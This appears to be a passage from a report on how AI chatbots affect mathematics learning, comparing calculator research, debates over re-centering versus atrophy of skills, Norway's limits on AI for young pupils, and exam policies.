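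*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 later studies, and the version Ellington published in 2003 is now the usual reference. Ellington separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. When calculators were allowed, students of every grade and ability did better, though their scores partly reflect the calculator's help. When they were not allowed, weaker students in all grades and average high-school students still improved at pencil-and-paper work. For average students up to grade 8 and strong students in all grades, calculators neither helped nor harmed basic operations. Problem solving improved in all grades.

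The same teachers' association, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, later published *Calculator Use*, a brief that draws on nearly 200 studies and also reports no harm to skills. So there was little support for the fear that calculators would ruin students' arithmetic, at least in the short run. But two of the main worries about chatbots are whether students retain their skills and whether they can apply them to new kinds of problems. Ellington had too little data for a significant result on the first question and could not analyze the second at all.

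The damage in grade 4 is hard to interpret. It fits Moradifam's view that calculators do harm when children use them before understanding place value and the basic operations. But if that were the reason, younger children should have been harmed too, and Hembree named no other grade as an exception. The grade 4 result may be due to chance, which is more likely to make one grade look bad when a reviewer compares many.

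Neither review tested Ralston's proposal. The main results come from classes that added calculators to traditional arithmetic teaching. They show that calculators need not harm that teaching, but they don't show that schools can drop it.

### How a chatbot differs from a calculator

Suppose one pipe fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 4, and a student has to work out how long they take together. With a calculator, the student must still know to add the rates, 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 of a tank per hour, and then divide 1 by 5/12 to get 2.4 hours. A student who averages 6 and 4 instead will get 5 hours from the calculator, and should notice that this is wrong because the faster pipe takes only 4 hours alone. A chatbot can choose the method, do the arithmetic, explain the steps and check the answer from a photograph of the question.

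Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that offloading to calculators was safe because students learned the basics first and the tool could do only a narrow part of the work. Students still had to learn to set up models and construct proofs, since a calculator can't do either. A chatbot produces plausible work at every level, so its limits don't make it necessary for students to learn any part of the course.

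Osano adds that a calculator is reliable at what it does, while a chatbot can be confidently wrong in ways a beginner can't detect. Better models weaken this second objection because they make fewer mistakes, but they strengthen the first because they leave less for the student to do.

Another difference is that students in these reviews used calculators under supervision, as part of classroom teaching. That is closer to the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone than to the Chinese students' use of chatbots for homework. Good results from planned lessons are weak evidence of what happens when students decide for themselves when to use the tool.

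### Re-centering or atrophy

Osano describes two possible futures for university mathematics. In the first, AI takes over routine work and teaching "re-centers" on what people still need to do, such as formulating problems, judging methods and criticizing proofs. In the second, these higher abilities atrophy, because students built them by doing the routine work that they now hand over. Each future depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

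| Future | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Re-centering | Models can do the routine work | Clearly true |
| Re-centering | People must still frame problems and judge results | True in part |
| Re-centering | Students can learn judgment with much less routine practice | Unknown |
| Atrophy | Students will hand over routine work before they have learned from it | Good evidence that many do |
| Atrophy | Judgment depends on having done such work | Plausible, but not for every kind of check |
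| Atrophy | No other activity builds the same understanding | Unknown |

The second premise is less certain than it was a year ago. Osano lists these abilities as ones that AI is weak at, but Moradifam points out that models are getting better at comparing approaches and finding flaws, and models have since proved famous theorems. The earlier lending example gives a better reason to think people will still need judgment. Someone had to decide whether to lend to an applicant with no debt and no income. A model could have flagged the case, but the lender would still have had to make the decision and bear the consequences.

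The skill a person needs to check a model's work depends on the kind of check. Osano calls a check bounded if anyone can carry it out with little effort and without redoing the work. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Suppose a chatbot reports that (1, −1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying the matrix by the vector gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2), which is (1, −1) again, so the eigenvalue is 1, not 3.

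A student who could not have found the eigenvectors can still run this check, which takes only four multiplications and two additions. Osano claims otherwise, but elsewhere in the paper accepts that people can confirm results they could not have produced. The atrophy argument therefore fails for checks like this one. Proof assistants provide more of them. Once someone has written a proof in Lean, the software checks whether each step is valid, which Osano treats as something only a competent person can judge. A person still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one.

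Other checks have no such shortcut. In Osano's main example, a lake holds a stock of fish, P, which changes at the yearly rate

rP(1 − P/K) − H

Here r is the growth rate of a small stock, K is the largest stock the lake can support, and H is the yearly catch. Natural growth is greatest when the stock P is half of K. It then equals rK/4, which is in theory the largest sustainable catch. If a chatbot assumes that r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, it will recommend a catch of 1,000 tonnes a year, and its arithmetic will be correct whether or not those values fit the lake.

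But suppose the lake can support only 8,000 tonnes. The stock can replace at most 800 tonnes a year, so a catch of 1,000 would reduce it from 5,000 tonnes to nothing in about 16 years. Even with the right value of K, fishing at the maximum leaves no margin for a bad year. Osano recommends answering with a range below the maximum and stating the assumptions behind it. Checking the answer by substitution won't show that the chatbot should have done this, so the user has to ask where the 10,000 came from and what happens if it is wrong.

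### Whether judgment needs routine practice

The fishery example shows that checking a model's answer can take real understanding, but it doesn't show that students need all the routine work Osano assigns. Before using AI, they must use partial fractions, a standard integration technique, to solve the equation for a lake without fishing. However, the danger in the chatbot's answer comes from the peak of the growth curve, which students could find from a graph or with school algebra. Someone who had experimented with a simulation of the lake might notice the danger just as quickly.

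Research on learning is compatible with both views. Sweller (1988) found that beginners can waste effort hunting for a solution, and recommended worked examples. Kapur (2008), by contrast, found that groups who struggled with hard problems unaided produced worse solutions at first but later outperformed groups who had received support, even on the type of problem the supported groups had practised. Osano, who cites both, argues that they agree that students have to do some of the thinking. Worked examples help students who explain the steps to themselves, and failure helps students who then get feedback.

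If that is right, a course could safely cut much of its hand calculation, but it couldn't replace it with reading finished solutions. Routine practice isn't enough on its own, either. Osano cites Selden and Selden (2003), who found that undergraduates were often poor at judging whether a proof was valid and relied on features such as its format and symbols. Those students had done years of ordinary exercises, and the study came long before chatbots.

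Experiments that gave students AI and then took it away mostly tested the skills the students had just practised, so they don't show whether losing those skills matters. Someone who has become slower at fractions might still notice that a method is wrong. A direct test could have one class do 60 integrals by hand while another does 20 and spends the time saved finding faults in a model's solutions. Both classes would then look for faults in solutions to unfamiliar problems, without AI. If the second class did as well or better, the case for assigning the other 40 integrals would be much weaker.

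Osano describes making students work by hand first as a bet on an open question. The bet seems reasonable for a first course, since too much practice wastes some time, while too little may leave a student struggling with everything built on that topic. This argument is less convincing as a reason to keep every technique in the syllabus.

### What mathematicians propose

In September 2025, around 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about the tedious parts of writing proofs. Some looked forward to escaping them, while others thought they might hold something essential to the craft.

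Commelin and colleagues lean toward re-centering. They write that if computers can carry out precisely defined tasks at scale, fluency may come to mean knowing which tasks to perform and why. They want universities to review their curricula to include more posing problems, communicating ideas and criticizing arguments, and to give students a say. They don't specify what should make way for the new material, or how much calculation students need before they can criticize an argument, so a department that adopted the proposal would still have to make those hard decisions.

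A working group formed after the meeting was more worried. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) warn that AI threatens the values of mathematical research, often affecting students and early-career mathematicians most, and that automation may leave a broader understanding of the field "permanently lost". They value proofs for explaining why something is true as well as for establishing that it is, so they suggest that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated results. Such a rule would apply to the Riemann proof, which came out in Lean five months later without a conventional paper.

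The declaration is mainly about research. Most of its recommendations concern disclosure, credit, publishing and independence from technology companies, and it contains no plan for teaching. But the worry about lost understanding applies to students too, because a field keeps its understanding only if new people acquire it.

They may have less reason to try. About 70% of the graduate students and postdocs surveyed in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. The survey result measures morale and career expectations, and a skill can be worth having even if fewer people can make a living from it.

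### Limits on AI for younger pupils

On June 19, 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced what Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) calls a near ban on generative AI for elementary pupils. Jungco (2026), in *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools*, reports that it covers grades 1 to 7, or ages 6 to 13, and starts with the new school year in late August. Støre argued, much as Osano did, that children must first learn to read, write and do arithmetic, and that careless use of AI makes them more likely to skip important steps.

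The word "ban" is a little too strong. *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, from the Norwegian news agency NTB, reports that the government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations. Under these, pupils in lower secondary school would use AI cautiously, and those in upper secondary school would learn to use it to prepare for further study and work. Children who need AI tools for particular reasons would keep them. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said that good AI could help with language learning and with adapting teaching to each pupil.

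Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* announced to schools a separate change to the curriculum itself. From August 1, 2026, teachers in grades 1 to 4 must take special care with digital devices of every kind and not let them dominate lessons.

There is little direct evidence for or against limits at these ages, because almost all the mathematics studies involve older students. On the ALEKS platform, fifth graders' time on word problems hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, so there was no clear sign that they were handing the work over to it. In China, students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than those in grades 10 to 12, but even the youngest were about as old as the oldest pupils covered by Norway's limits. Teacher-led lessons with AI raised scores in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone, which is a reason to limit unsupervised use more strictly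 than use in class.

The Next Web's *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* also notes that it is unclear whether AI use in Norwegian schools had reached a level that would do measurable harm. The policy is therefore a precaution. It probably does little harm to children who are still learning to add, but it does not restrict chatbot use at home. Researchers will also find it hard to tell whether the policy worked, because it covers the whole country at once. Norway could have found out by introducing the limits a year earlier in some randomly chosen municipalities.

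Other governments have chosen differently. Denmark's education ministry, in *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen*, advises schools to use generative AI only where it makes academic and educational sense, and expects pupils to be able to take their final tests without it. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that Japan has urged special caution with children under 13 since 2023, and that the United Arab Emirates is making AI a required part of schooling.

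### Tools that withhold answers

The UK Department for Education's 2026 guidance favors tools that withhold answers. The Turkish experiment gives this approach some support, since its guarded tutor avoided the plain chatbot's harm, though it didn't measurably improve learning. But a student who finds the school's tutor annoying can open another chatbot. Schools can reasonably prefer such tools to ones that give answers freely, but shouldn't expect them to stop students from copying homework.

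### Exams and practice without AI

Osano rejects any policy that depends on catching students who use AI, because detection software is unreliable, biased against people writing in a second language and hardly works on symbols. Instead, students would show what they can do alone in supervised or oral exams, and would do other work openly with AI, keeping a record of how they used it.

Norwegian politicians have proposed similar changes. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utdannings- og forskningskomiteen*, a parliamentary committee considers a proposal to give every school a locked browser for written tests throughout the year, along with changes to the form of exams.

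There is a strong case for using supervised exams to find out what students know. Time spent on word problems in the ALEKS placement test fell among students who took it at home, but not among those who were supervised. It is less clear whether such exams make students learn more. The Chinese students took closed-book exams every month and had entrance exams ahead of them, yet many still seem to have used AI to do their homework, and the monthly exams revealed the loss of learning but did not prevent it.

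Oral exams can go further, because an examiner who doubts that a student understands a step can ask about it. But giving 300 students 20 minutes each would take one examiner 100 hours, not counting marking or appeals, and Moradifam adds that it is hard to keep the exams consistent across large classes. AI might eventually conduct them, but Moradifam considers it an open question whether it could do so reliably when a lot depends on the result. Students might also find ways to trick it.

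Osano would also move the first practice of each skill from homework into class, where students would work on paper and a teacher could see who was stuck. This follows from the evidence that students have chatbots do their homework when nobody is watching. It also needs no devices, which matters in universities where many students lack a good internet connection. But class time is limited, and no trial has compared this with ordinary homework in a course where students have chatbots.

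Osano expects that students would have little reason to offload practice if it didn't count toward their grades. The fraction experiments cast some doubt on this. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, yet most of those with a chatbot said they used it mainly to get answers. They were adults who may have wanted to finish quickly, but many students want that too.
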